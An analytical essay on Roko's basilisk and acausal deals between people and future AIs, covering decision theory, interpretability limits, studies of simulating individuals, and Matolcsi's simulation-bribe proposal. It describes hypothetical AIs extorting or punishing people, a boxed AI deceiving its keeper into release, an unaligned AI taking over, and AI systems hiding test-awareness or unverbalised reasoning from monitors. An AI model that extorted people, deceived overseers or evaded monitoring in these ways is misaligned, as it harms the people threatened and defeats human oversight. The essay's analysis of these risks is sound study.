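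Alice's expectations of Bob should also depend on whether he knows that she modelled him. If he doubts that anyone predicted him, he has little reason to keep a promise he would gain by breaking, and Alice, if she predicts him accurately, will expect him to cheat.

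## What people today can know about a future AI

Alice could work out what Bob would do because she had his source code. Nobody has the source code of a superintelligent AI that does not exist yet, so anyone who fears Roko's AI has to rely on general ideas about what such a system would be like. Those ideas can frighten people, but the AI has a reason to punish only if the ideas depend on what it will actually do.

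### Imagining an AI without its code

The two calculators described by Yudkowsky and Soares agree because both carry out the same sum. Alice's model of Bob matches him for the same reason. A person who imagines a future AI from films, blog posts and worry does none of the AI's reasoning, so what they imagine would be the same whatever the AI decided.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 LessWrong post for readers distressed by the idea, suggests that simulating an AI closely enough to make a conditional deal with it would take something like a planet-sized brain, and that vaguely imagining the AI does not count. The size is a guess. If Critch is right that proofs can take much less computation than simulations, an ordinary brain might be enough if the proof is short. But the proof would need true premises about how the AI makes decisions, and nobody can get those from a design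 that does not exist.

A future AI's absence leaves people today without evidence about it, but does not by itself rule out a link between its choice and theirs. Another LessWrong discussion, *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, quotes an argument to the contrary, that an AI did not control its source code before anyone wrote it, so it cannot have been following a policy when people were deciding whether to help. That argument would rule out a link even if someone had somehow written out the AI's exact program a century early and worked out what it would do. Yet in that case, a logical decision theorist running the program would still treat the forecast as depending on its choice.

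### Many possible AIs with opposed demands

Without the code, people would have to work out what kind of AI is most likely, and different AIs would want different things. Roko's AI wanted people to give money to reduce existential risks, which include the risk of a hostile AI. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an April 2026 post that defends a version of the argument, replaces it with an AI that simply wants to exist. Paying for safety research might satisfy the first AI but obstruct the second. Another AI might punish anyone who gave in to either, to discourage blackmail by its rivals. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky suggested a milder remedy, in which a friendly AI could cancel out whatever people had done under real acausal blackmail so that blackmailers gained nothing.

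Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, because the believer gives up little and might gain an infinite reward. Denis Diderot replied that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". There might even be a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits to the philosopher Michael Martin.

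The philosopher Craig Duncan examines this reply in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* and concludes that naming a rival god is not enough. He imagines two lotteries that draw from an urn of a million marbles, one of them white. One pays out unless the white marble is drawn, and the other pays out only if it is. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet the first is obviously better. Duncan instead treats the prize as finite but as large as anyone likes. The wager then depends on which god is more probable, even if both are very improbable.

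The same comparison works for AIs. Let *a* be the chance that some AI will punish a person for refusing to help, and *b* the chance that some AI will punish them for helping. If the punishment does harm *H* and helping costs *L*, then helping is the better bet only if:

(*a* − *b*) × *H* > *L*

If *L* is 10 and *H* is ten million, *a* has to exceed *b* by more than one in a million. If the person knows only that each chance lies between one in a million and one in a thousand, they can't tell which is larger, or whether helping would make them safer. Imagining a worse punishment doesn't resolve this, because *H* multiplies the difference between *a* and *b* whether that difference is positive or negative. Duncan reaches the same conclusion about gods. Scripture gives weak support to a god who saves only Christians, but a god who rewards people for respecting a lack of evidence would be less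 unjust, and people can't weigh these considerations precisely enough to tell which god is likelier.

A participant in *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* pointed out that the analogy with gods is imperfect, because people build AIs to do useful work rather than picking them at random from all possible minds, most of which could not do that work. Another participant suggested that almost any AI might benefit from earlier support for AI research. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the AI would come from the same planet as its targets, perhaps within decades, which makes it much less far-fetched than the stranger in Pascal's mugging. It also argues that rival AIs clever enough to threaten people acausally should be able to coordinate instead of making demands that cancel out.

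These are reasonable grounds for thinking that *a* might be larger than *b*, so the many-gods reply is not enough to dismiss the fear. But the AIs would have to coordinate on a demand that living people could identify, and "help AI along" is too vague, because helping one laboratory may make a rival's AI less likely to exist. More importantly, the comparison only helps a person decide whether to be afraid. It doesn't give any AI a reason to punish, because the person would make the same estimates if the AI were bluffing.

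### An unknown decision theory and changeable goals

Even someone who knew which AI would be built would need to know how it makes decisions, because an AI that follows CDT has no reason to punish people for choices they have already made. It might not go on following CDT, since an advanced AI might be able to rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein considered what a CDT agent would change about itself. It would change itself to do well against future predictors, because the change would cause them to predict something different. But it would see no point in changing how it responds to predictions based on information collected before the change.

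A variant of the stock-market case, called Retro Blackmail, illustrates this. The researcher has a copy of the AI's original source code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Committing to refuse blackmail would protect it. A CDT agent reasons that the researcher already has the code, so nothing it does now can affect the forecast. It therefore doesn't commit, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus. A logical decision theorist would notice that the researcher, to forecast its choice, has to work through the same deliberation and reach the same conclusion, so it would commit.

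Soares and Fallenstein present this as a flaw in CDT, but it would protect people alive today. An AI that began with CDT and improved itself by CDT's standards would have no interest in threatening people who made their choices before it existed. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* quotes a LessWrong user, Tailcalled, who made much the same objection to Roko's argument. The post replies that acausal links can run backwards in time, so an AI that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can would gain by making such threats. An AI that already reasons acausally might agree, but this gives a CDT agent no reason to start reasoning that way.

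A CDT agent might care about the past if it thought it might be only a model in the mind of someone deciding whether to help, because its choice could then cause that person's decision. To take this possibility seriously, it would have to believe that people can imagine an AI in enough detail for the imagined AI to deliberate.

The AI's goals may change too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. A stranger threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources, and the AI might comply even if it saw only a one in a trillion chance that the threat was real. To escape such threats, it might change its goals so that complying no longer looked worthwhile. This would be unusual, since an agent normally serves its present goals best by keeping them.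 But a person today would have to predict what the AI will want after training and after any changes it makes to itself.

### How much researchers can read in existing models

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, does not yet let researchers read off how a finished AI would behave in a situation it has never met. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

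One promising tool translates a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works, into ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out too much, the rebuilt numbers are wrong, so the descriptions become more informative with training. However, the training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful to what the model is doing.

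Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The tool succeeded here, but these cases show how hard it would be to learn about Bob by testing a copy of him, since this works only if the copy can't recognise the test.

A model's written reasoning may also become less informative, as Lindsey warned, because the model does more of its thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

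Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but noted that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to laboratories' models with non-public designs. testingthewaters also recalled that the field had early hopes of anticipating the safety problems of powerful models that nobody had built yet. Cammarata's approach might help with that if future models resemble present ones. But it requires an existing network to examine, and understanding individual neurons is much less than knowing whether the whole system would punish people for something they did decades ago.

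### Whether anyone could become a target on purpose

Yudkowsky claimed in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a blackmail target, even by trying. Someone trying to become a target would have to single out one AI from all those that might exist, find out how it would make decisions, and establish that it would punish a refusal. Their method would also have to show that a bluffing AI would not carry out the punishment. Someone who simply decides to believe in the punishment would not meet this last requirement, because they would believe a bluffing AI too.

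Yudkowsky described this as his understanding at the time and did not offer a proof. He also withheld some other obstacles in case his published reasoning was flawed. This makes the claim harder to assess, but the obstacles he published support it well. Interpretability research from 2026 gives little reason to think the claim has become false, since even people with full access to a model can't yet predict its behaviour with the required confidence.

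The claim does not cover dealings between AIs. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that acausal extortion probably fails between humans and AIs, but worried about what would happen once advanced AI existed. Two AIs might know far more about each other than any person knows about either.

### What general reasoning can establish

Defenders of Roko's argument can point out that people can predict some of what a future AI will want without seeing its code. A person with no idea how a chess program works can predict that it will usually value a queen more than a pawn. In the same way, people can predict that most capable AIs will want resources and will wish they had existed sooner. But a bluffing AI would want the same things, so people can learn from this prediction only what an AI might demand from them.

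*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* has a more interesting version of this reply. Suppose people and future AIs both consider the same abstract question of whether an AI would gain by punishing people who did not help create it. If the answer is yes, people who work this out have a reason to help, which makes punishment worthwhile and so confirms the answer. This could supply the missing link between them, because they would be like two calculators doing the same sum.

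The post concedes that the answer "no" might confirm itself in the same way. If people expect no punishment, they don't help, and an AI would gain nothing by punishing them. To choose between the two answers, the post cites the many people whom the argument disturbs. But they would be just as afraid if every future AI were going to bluff, so their fear does not show that an AI would gain by punishing. People's predictions would also be linked to an AI's decision only if people reasoned correctly about what it would gain. Specialists still disagree about how ideal agents would respond to threats, so a frightened reader's answer is unlikely to be a reliable guide to what an AI will conclude. An AI that understood this would have less reason to punish.

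A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why punishment would not be worthwhile if it made people only slightly more likely to cooperate. The answer depends on how much the punisher loses by punishing. In the running example, the punisher gains 100 from each target who complies and loses 10 for each one it punishes, and 30% of targets comply. Following through is then worthwhile only if it raises compliance by more than 7 percentage points. But a superintelligence might lose very little by punishing someone. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that it could reduce the loss further by punishing people only in a small, random selection of possible worlds, which resembles Schelling's advice to make the smallest threat that works. If it lost a millionth as much by punishing someone as it gained when someone complied, raising compliance by one in a million would be enough.

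The case against Roko has a real gap, because nobody can prove that people's vague ideas about future AIs have no connection with what those AIs will do. But any connection could also discourage compliance. The people most able to recognise a real threat may be the most determined to refuse, in which case following through would reduce compliance. If punishment takes an AI few resources, a tiny connection is enough to justify it, but that connection still has to exist. Imagining a vast harm doesn't create one either, since it makes people more likely to obey a bluffing AI as well as one that would follow through.

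### An AI built to punish

People could deliberately create the missing link between a future AI's design and what people today know about it. For example, a group could announce that it is building an AI that will punish everyone who refused to support the project, and publish the design. Readers could then see what the AI is meant to do, and they would have seen something else if the group had designed it differently. The builders could make punishing these people one of the AI's goals, so it would not need an unusual decision theory to carry out the threat.

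If a group publishes the design of an AI that will enforce its threat, the threat is an ordinary causal one, because people read the design and it affects what they do. A CDT agent could make such a threat or give in to one. The AI's role is like that of the automatic retaliation that Cold War strategists discussed. If the group kept the design secret, it would deter nobody, like the unannounced doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

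Readers would still have to decide how far to trust the announcement. Suppose they think the group has a 1% chance of building the first superintelligent AI, and that if it does, there is a 10% chance that the published rule will still be in force. Someone who refuses to pay then has a 0.1% chance of being punished. If supporters escape punishment, paying $1,000 is worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than $1 million to avoid certain punishment. The chance that the rule stays in force could be very low, because once the money has arrived, the builders have little reason to keep a rule that may be expensive or dangerous to carry out, and their supporters might never learn that they had removed it.

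Each person who gives in also increases the danger to everyone else by making the group more likely to succeed. If the group can't succeed without public support, people are safe as long as they all refuse. To be in danger, they would first have to converge on building this AI rather than any other, even though hardly anyone wants it to exist. They also have remedies that Alice didn't have against Bob. The people threatening them are alive and have made their demands in public, so the authorities can arrest them and shut the project down.

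## What a future AI could know about people today

Records of people alive today may last for centuries, and a future AI could learn a great deal from them. If a bank statement showed that Alice gave nothing to AI research, and her messages showed that she had already read Roko's argument, the AI could tell that she refused. But it has a reason to punish refusals only if a different policy would have changed what she did, and it could not learn that from her actions alone.

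### What Alice did and what she would have done

Suppose Alice refused to pay. She may never yield to threats, or she may have correctly worked out that this AI would be bluffing, but would have paid one that really punished people. Her bank statement would look the same in either case. If she had paid, the statement would not show whether she would also have paid a bluffing AI.

A patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) considers whether a "digital twin", a computer model of a particular person, could supply the missing outcome. Researchers can run the twin under both conditions, but they can check its prediction only for the condition the person actually faced. With a good experiment, they can also check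 the twins' average predictions for each group, but they can never check how the two outcomes are related in one individual.

For example, suppose 40% of people comply with a real threat and 30% with a bluff. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the share who would comply only with the real threat could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, because some people might comply only with the bluff.

An AI deciding whether to punish doesn't need the individual answers, since the inequality for threats uses only the average difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀. But measuring even that difference requires two groups of people, one facing an AI that follows through and one facing an AI that bluffs. Only one group will exist, because whichever AI people eventually build will have one policy towards them. Laudy warns that a twin that is accurate under familiar conditions may be inaccurate under conditions that nobody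 has observed.

The AI could simulate the missing group, but it is unclear what the simulation would change. The AI's policy left no trace in Alice's world, so in an accurate simulation she would see the same blog posts and bank balance whatever the policy was, and she would make the same choice. The better the AI's model of her, the clearer it would be that punishing her would have made no difference. The policy could affect her choice only if she had somehow worked out what it really was, which people today seem unable to do.

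### How well models predict particular people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey. In the paper's original version, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

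The researchers have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations based on the interviews alone get 69.4% of the survey answers right, and adding other survey responses raises this to 72.8%. People repeat their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the best simulations are 92% as accurate as the people themselves. But always guessing the most common answer gets 59.3% right, which is already 75% as accurate. A fairer summary is that the best simulations close about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency.

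The simulations did much worse at predicting how participants played five economic games for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using each person's own earlier choices gave 0.21. The simulated players chose too much like textbook money-maximisers, and more information about each person did not correct this. Deciding whether to give in to a threat is probably more like playing these games than answering an opinion survey.

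A larger test gave more discouraging results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. It ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict which people will give higher answers than others, with 1 being perfect.

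| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (random answers)** | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| **Nothing (the model's own guess)** | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| **14 demographic facts** | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| **Over 500 earlier answers** | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than a few demographic facts did. The answers helped somewhat more with telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak.

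The same kind of twin had looked better in an earlier test. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that those twins matched people's answers about 88% as well as people matched their own when asked again. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reconstructed that test and found that giving everyone the average human answer would have scored about 93%. The average answer also beat the simulations in the other three datasets they examined. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concluded that, on personality questionnaires, a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual.

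The revised study by Park and colleagues is more favourable, since its simulations clearly did better than guessing the most common answer. This may be partly because of the newer model and partly because of the subject matter. The General Social Survey asks about many political and social attitudes, and Ahn and colleagues found that simulations captured far more of what was distinctive about individuals on policy questions than on other questions.

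Training a model specifically to predict human behaviour also helps. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Its average accuracy in predicting individuals across 29 areas of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for general-purpose models. This is an improvement, but Chiron is still far from able to predict reliably what a particular person will do.

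Errors may also be most common where a threatener most needs accurate predictions. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 predicted people's choices in three strategic games from what they had said beforehand. GPT-5 was more accurate than human forecasters on average, but it was much less accurate about people who defected than about people who cooperated.

### How much better prediction could get

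A superintelligence would presumably do much better than any of these models. To estimate how much improvement is possible, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which the same people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and looked at how far each answer departed from the average. About 61% of the variation in these departures was stable over time, and the other 39% was noise that no predictor could be expected to capture. The simulations accounted for only about 5% of the variation, leaving most of the predictable part unexplained.

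Some of what they missed was in the records. A simple statistical method with the same information about each person accounted for about 15% of the variation, though it could also learn from other people's answers to the question. A better model might therefore get much more from the same data.

However, most of what is stable in a person's answers is specific to each question. Knowing that someone likes jazz, for instance, barely helps to predict whether they like coriander. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the simulation recovered about 10%. Records are most useful when they cover the very thing to be predicted. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, a 2026 study of people's movements in Shenzhen, models tried to pick each person's next destination from 100 candidates. Six days of movement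 history raised their success rate from 5.6% to 18.5%, but adding age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference.

There is no record of how people respond to a proven threat from a future AI, because nobody has faced one. If two people leave identical records but would have responded differently, even a very intelligent AI could not tell them apart from the records alone. An AI that arrives within their lifetimes could question them, but they would have a motive to give whatever answer seemed safest.

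### Acting on a guess about the AI

Even if the AI knew everything about Alice, that would not be enough for a bargain, because her choice must also depend on what the AI would actually do. People readily act on guesses about an AI instead.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, showed this with a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and had filled Box B only if it predicted that they would leave Box A. In fact, the AI made no predictions. In the larger of two experiments with this design, 42% to 45% of these participants left Box A, compared with 15% of those who believed that a random process had filled Box B.

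The participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy and guessed, on average, that it was right about 62% of the time. With these prizes, the calculation used for Newcomb's problem implies that an EDT agent should leave the dollar only if it thinks the predictor is more than two-thirds accurate. Those who left the dollar also had much the same opinion of the AI as those who took it. So it would be hard to infer from people's choices which decision theory they follow, if they follow one at all.

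If the experimenters had wanted as many people as possible to leave the dollar, getting them to believe in the predictor would have been enough. Building a real predictor would have gained the experimenters nothing, since the participants could not have told the difference. Likewise, if someone complied because she imagined that a future AI would punish her for refusing, the AI would gain nothing by making the threat real.

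People respond when they can see what the predictor does. In another experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result of each. The share leaving the dollar fell when Box B was always empty and held steady when it was always full. About 31% of the people whose Box B was always empty still left the dollar in the fifth round. People deciding whether to fear a future AI get no practice rounds, so their guesses can't improve this way.

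This also puts the future AI in a worse position than the investor who could pay to simulate a company's AI. The investor could refuse the deal if she disliked what she found, and the company knew it. The future AI studies Alice after she has acted, and she acted without learning anything about what it would do.

### Resolutions that people cannot guarantee

If people could bind themselves to refuse, they could protect both their safety and their money. But they cannot rewrite their own code, as Kokotajlo thought an AI might, and Parfit's hitchhiker could not become trustworthy just by deciding to. People can sign contracts or put their savings out of reach, but they have no comparable way to guarantee how they will react to a frightening argument ten years from now.

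Even a small chance of lapsing each month adds up over years. Suppose a resolution has a 1% chance of failing each month, independently of other months. Over ten years, someone who intends to refuse, but could pay the whole demand in one bad month, has a 70% chance of paying, while someone who intends to comply by donating every month has a 30% chance of never missing a payment. It would be even harder to keep donating one's entire disposable income, as in Roko's version of the demand.

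A person who usually refuses to pay but sometimes gives in may still be fairly safe from punishment, so her inconsistency mostly costs her money. In the running example, if she panics and pays 5% of the time whether or not the AI would really punish her, a bluff is worth 5 to the AI and a real threat is worth −4.5. Her lapses would give the AI a reason to punish only if they were more common when the threat was real, and panic is a poor guide to whether a threat is real.

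A person's firm commitment to comply with a threat doesn't give the threatener a reason to carry it out either, because a bluffer would benefit from that commitment just as much. If she occasionally misses a payment through forgetfulness or hardship, punishing her would not have prevented it.

Many people may not need to commit to refusing acausal blackmail, because someone who isn't moved by the threat at all is already as unresponsive as someone who has resolved to refuse. One participant in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, an online discussion of Roko's argument, thought that human psychology can't process acausal blackmail, so nobody changes what they invest in because of it. The same participant had met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for helping to create it. This is only an anecdote, and the argument clearly does distress some people.

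### Working with whole classes of people

A defender of Roko's argument can reply that the AI could study a group, such as everyone who read the argument and took it seriously, without understanding each individual. It could then estimate whether a policy of punishing people who refused to help would have made the group more helpful overall.

Doubts about predicting individuals apply less to predicting averages, because errors about particular people tend to cancel out. Current models are already much better at predicting averages than individuals. In experiments kept out of its training data, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of about 90% of the effects. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the sizes of the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, although they were typically about five times too large.

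But if every member of the class would have acted the same way whatever the AI's policy, the policy's average effect on their actions is exactly zero. The AI would also still have to find out which members had refused.

If punishing people takes the AI almost no resources, even a tiny average effect on compliance would be enough to make it worthwhile. But the AI would find it very hard to establish that such an effect exists, or even whether it is positive. Suppose that about 30% of people comply and that a real threat raises this by one person in a million. Even a perfect experiment would need more than a trillion people in each group to distinguish the effect from chance, far more than have ever lived.

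Simulated people could fill in for missing real ones, but the result would depend on the simulator. One of the five experiments had almost no effect on the real participants, but simulations based on demographics showed a clear effect, and simulations based on survey answers showed one in the opposite direction. A superintelligence would have far better simulators, so it might be able to settle the question, but people today can't know what answer it would get.

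### The possibility of already being a simulation

Another version of the threat is meant to avoid the problem of punishing people for past decisions. The AI would simulate people as they decide whether to help it, and punish the simulated people who refuse. Anyone facing that decision would then have to wonder whether they were a simulation.

The philosopher Adam Elga gave the classic version in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a safe base on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. He learns from the message that the Force has made an exact duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of his base. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture the duplicate. Even if Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to a duplicate, he can't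 tell whether he is the duplicate, so Elga concludes that he should surrender.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider the two possibilities equally likely. He supports this with the story of Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and make the duplicate whatever the result. When Al wakes up, he doesn't know which of the two he is. Elga makes three claims about what he should think:

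1. He should think heads is 10% likely, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he found out that he was the original, he should still think heads was 10% likely, because the researchers made the duplicate either way.
3. Suppose he found out instead that either he is the original and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. He should still think heads was 10% likely. This is like a case in which only the original wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Al knew that someone would wake up feeling exactly like this, so waking up tells him nothing about the coin.

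These claims are consistent only if Al thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. The third claim is the controversial one, and some critics say it assumes what Elga is trying to prove. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects more generally that such principles wrongly treat uncertainty as known odds and can lead to incoherent beliefs.

If Elga is right, and an AI will run a thousand copies of Alice as she decides whether to comply, she should be about 99.9% confident that she is one of them. Her choice would then cause her own reward or punishment, so even a CDT agent would have a reason to comply. This extends Roko's argument to targets who don't follow an unusual decision theory.

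But Alice hasn't received a message from an organisation that never lies. Elga's principle is a rule for dividing her confidence among the people in a single possible world who share her experiences. She can't use it to work out how likely an AI is to ever create the copies, and Elga calls it absurd to give equal weight to every imaginable world with such people.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to fill this gap with a calculation. In an ordinary world, perhaps one person in ten thousand ever considers this threat. In a universe full of simulations made for the purpose, nearly everyone does. Considering the threat would therefore multiply the odds that you are in the simulated universe by 10,000, raising a probability of one in a million to about 1%.

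The calculation assumes that you are a random draw from everyone who exists, which is disputed. Its author pointed out that the same reasoning would favour any theory on which most minds are thinking exactly your thoughts, and might lead to solipsism. The author also acknowledged an alternative view, on which exactly one of you exists under either hypothesis, so your experience favours neither.

To make exact copies, the AI would also need much more information than ordinary records contain. It could invent plausible people instead, and Alice might be one of them, but an invented person who gives in does nothing to bring the AI into existence.

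A more serious difficulty is that the AI benefits only from help that real people gave, and those people could not see whether it would run any simulations. The possibility of being a simulation gives people another reason to be afraid, but someone with that fear will help whether or not the simulations ever exist, so the AI has no reason to use computing power on them. Dr. Evil's case is different because the Defense Force never lies, so it could not have sent the message without making the duplicate.

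An AI might still simulate people for some other purpose and treat them according to what they chose. But a person who takes this possibility seriously would also need to know which choice the AI would reward. Elga noticed a similar problem. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by creating hundreds of artificial minds with experiences just like his and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of its own, and he could respond with millions. Elga was uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

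Rival AIs could compete in the same way. If one AI punished people in a thousand simulations for refusing to help it, and another rewarded them in a million simulations for refusing, refusing would be the better bet. An AI could also use simulations to reward people for helping, as part of a friendly bargain. To decide whether to help, Alice would have to estimate how many simulations of each kind there will ever be, but her experience would be the same in all of them.

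## Whether people and a future AI could strike a deal that helps both

Both sides want a useful deal to succeed, which is not true of a threat. If people and a future AI could not make even such a deal, the main obstacle would be how little they can know about each other, not anything specific to threats.

### When the AI makes the promise

In the simplest deal, people help an AI now and it repays them once it is powerful. Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, argued in 2022 that an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would not repay anyone.

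He imagined an AI that wants only paperclips and can't leave its box until a human keeper lets it out. The keeper thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI will hand over half the universe in return. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than waiting for the next AI, so the keeper opens the box. But an AI that meant to keep everything would have looked the same to this keeper, so it would also have got out, and it would have ended up with twice as many paperclips as an honest one.

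The keeper's choice doesn't depend on what the AI would really do, so the AI has no reason to keep its word. Soares thought that anyone who understood an AI well enough to tell whether it would keep its word could probably build one that wanted to help people anyway. The same objection applies to the hope that a future AI will reward people for helping to create it.

### When people make the promise

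Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reverses the roles, so that people pay the AI. He considers two kinds of world. In one, people build an AI that shares their goals and go on to settle a large part of the universe. In the other, an unaligned AI takes over. He proposes that people in the successful worlds do the following:

1. They simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, so convincingly that a young AI can't tell that its world is a simulation.
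2. When an unaligned AI takes over a simulated world, they watch how it treats the people there.
3. If it leaves them alive and free on Earth, and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them, they give it ten real planets.
4. If it harms them, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before rewriting itself, they stop it. At best, it gets a server to run on.

An AI that takes over a real world then has to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. A paperclip maximiser should therefore spare them if it thinks it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being in such a simulation. It can still take the rest of the universe. It may eventually become sure that its world is real, but by then it will already have bound itself to sparing people.

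Matolcsi considers this a form of acausal trade, in which people in the worlds where they succeed give up resources to save the lives of people in the worlds where they fail. Soares had criticised schemes in which people ask an AI for half the universe and then compensate it from that half. In Matolcsi's version, people ask for very little and compensate the AI with resources they already control.

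### What sparing people would cost

The AI might lose much more than a planet, because it may start expanding later if it can't strip the Earth for materials. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Matolcsi also allows for alien civilisations that might claim territory first, and estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million of its resources from a year's delay.

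Suppose that people succeed in a share *s* of comparable worlds and unaligned AIs take over the rest. Each world has the same resources, and the AI values them equally wherever they are. If the AI gives up a share *c* of its universe to spare people, and successful people pay a share *r* of theirs, the AI gains from the deal if:

*s* × *r* > (1 − *s*) × *c*

With *c* at one part in 100 million, successful people would have to pay more than these amounts:

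| Share of worlds where people succeed | Share of their resources they must pay |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 1 part in 100 million |
| **10%** | 1 part in 11 million |
| **1%** | 1 part in 1 million |
| **1 in a million** | 1 part in 100 |

Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to raise one part in ten million, which is just sufficient for the deal if people succeed in 10% of worlds. If they succeed in fewer than about one world in 100 million, even giving up everything would be too little.

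The deal could also require a greater sacrifice than this because, as one critic pointed out, each year of delay gives someone another chance to build a rival AI. Matolcsi concedes that the offer would not stop an AI from killing a great many people if that made its takeover more likely to succeed.

### Who has to understand whom

Roko's argument requires people alive today to predict what a future AI will do. In Matolcsi's proposal, their successors make this prediction with the help of superintelligent AIs. They could simulate the development of AI many times and watch how each system behaves, so the present state of interpretability matters much less.

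They still wouldn't know which AI had taken over in any particular failed world. Soares objected that one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that the successors could simulate the whole range of AIs that people might build and reward each kind about as often as it occurs. Soares then argued that far more civilisations are plausible than actually exist, so nearly all the rewards would go to AIs that had never taken over anywhere.

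Matolcsi offered Soares a bet, and while they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that real AIs should take the deal as long as they can't predict any difference between their own goals and those of the simulated AIs.

The AI must also predict whether the successors would keep their side of the deal. One commenter suggested that a young AI would put the chance at 50% and still find the deal worthwhile. But an AI that spares people because of a rough guess would spare them whether or not the successors kept their side, so the successors gain nothing by keeping it.

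Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who accepts much of the proposal, raised a similar problem. The AI makes most of its sacrifice during its takeover and soon afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations. If the successors know that its choice didn't depend on theirs, they have no strategic reason to reward it, and an AI that realises this has no reason to spare anyone. Bluffing is therefore a problem for promises too, though here people are the ones who might bluff.

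### Whether the simulations matter

Soares argued that an AI could tell when it had reached the real world. For example, the real world offers far more computing power than a simulation of it could, and an AI could check this by solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence, but he thinks a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could fool a young AI, especially if the AI would lose its reward by running the tests.

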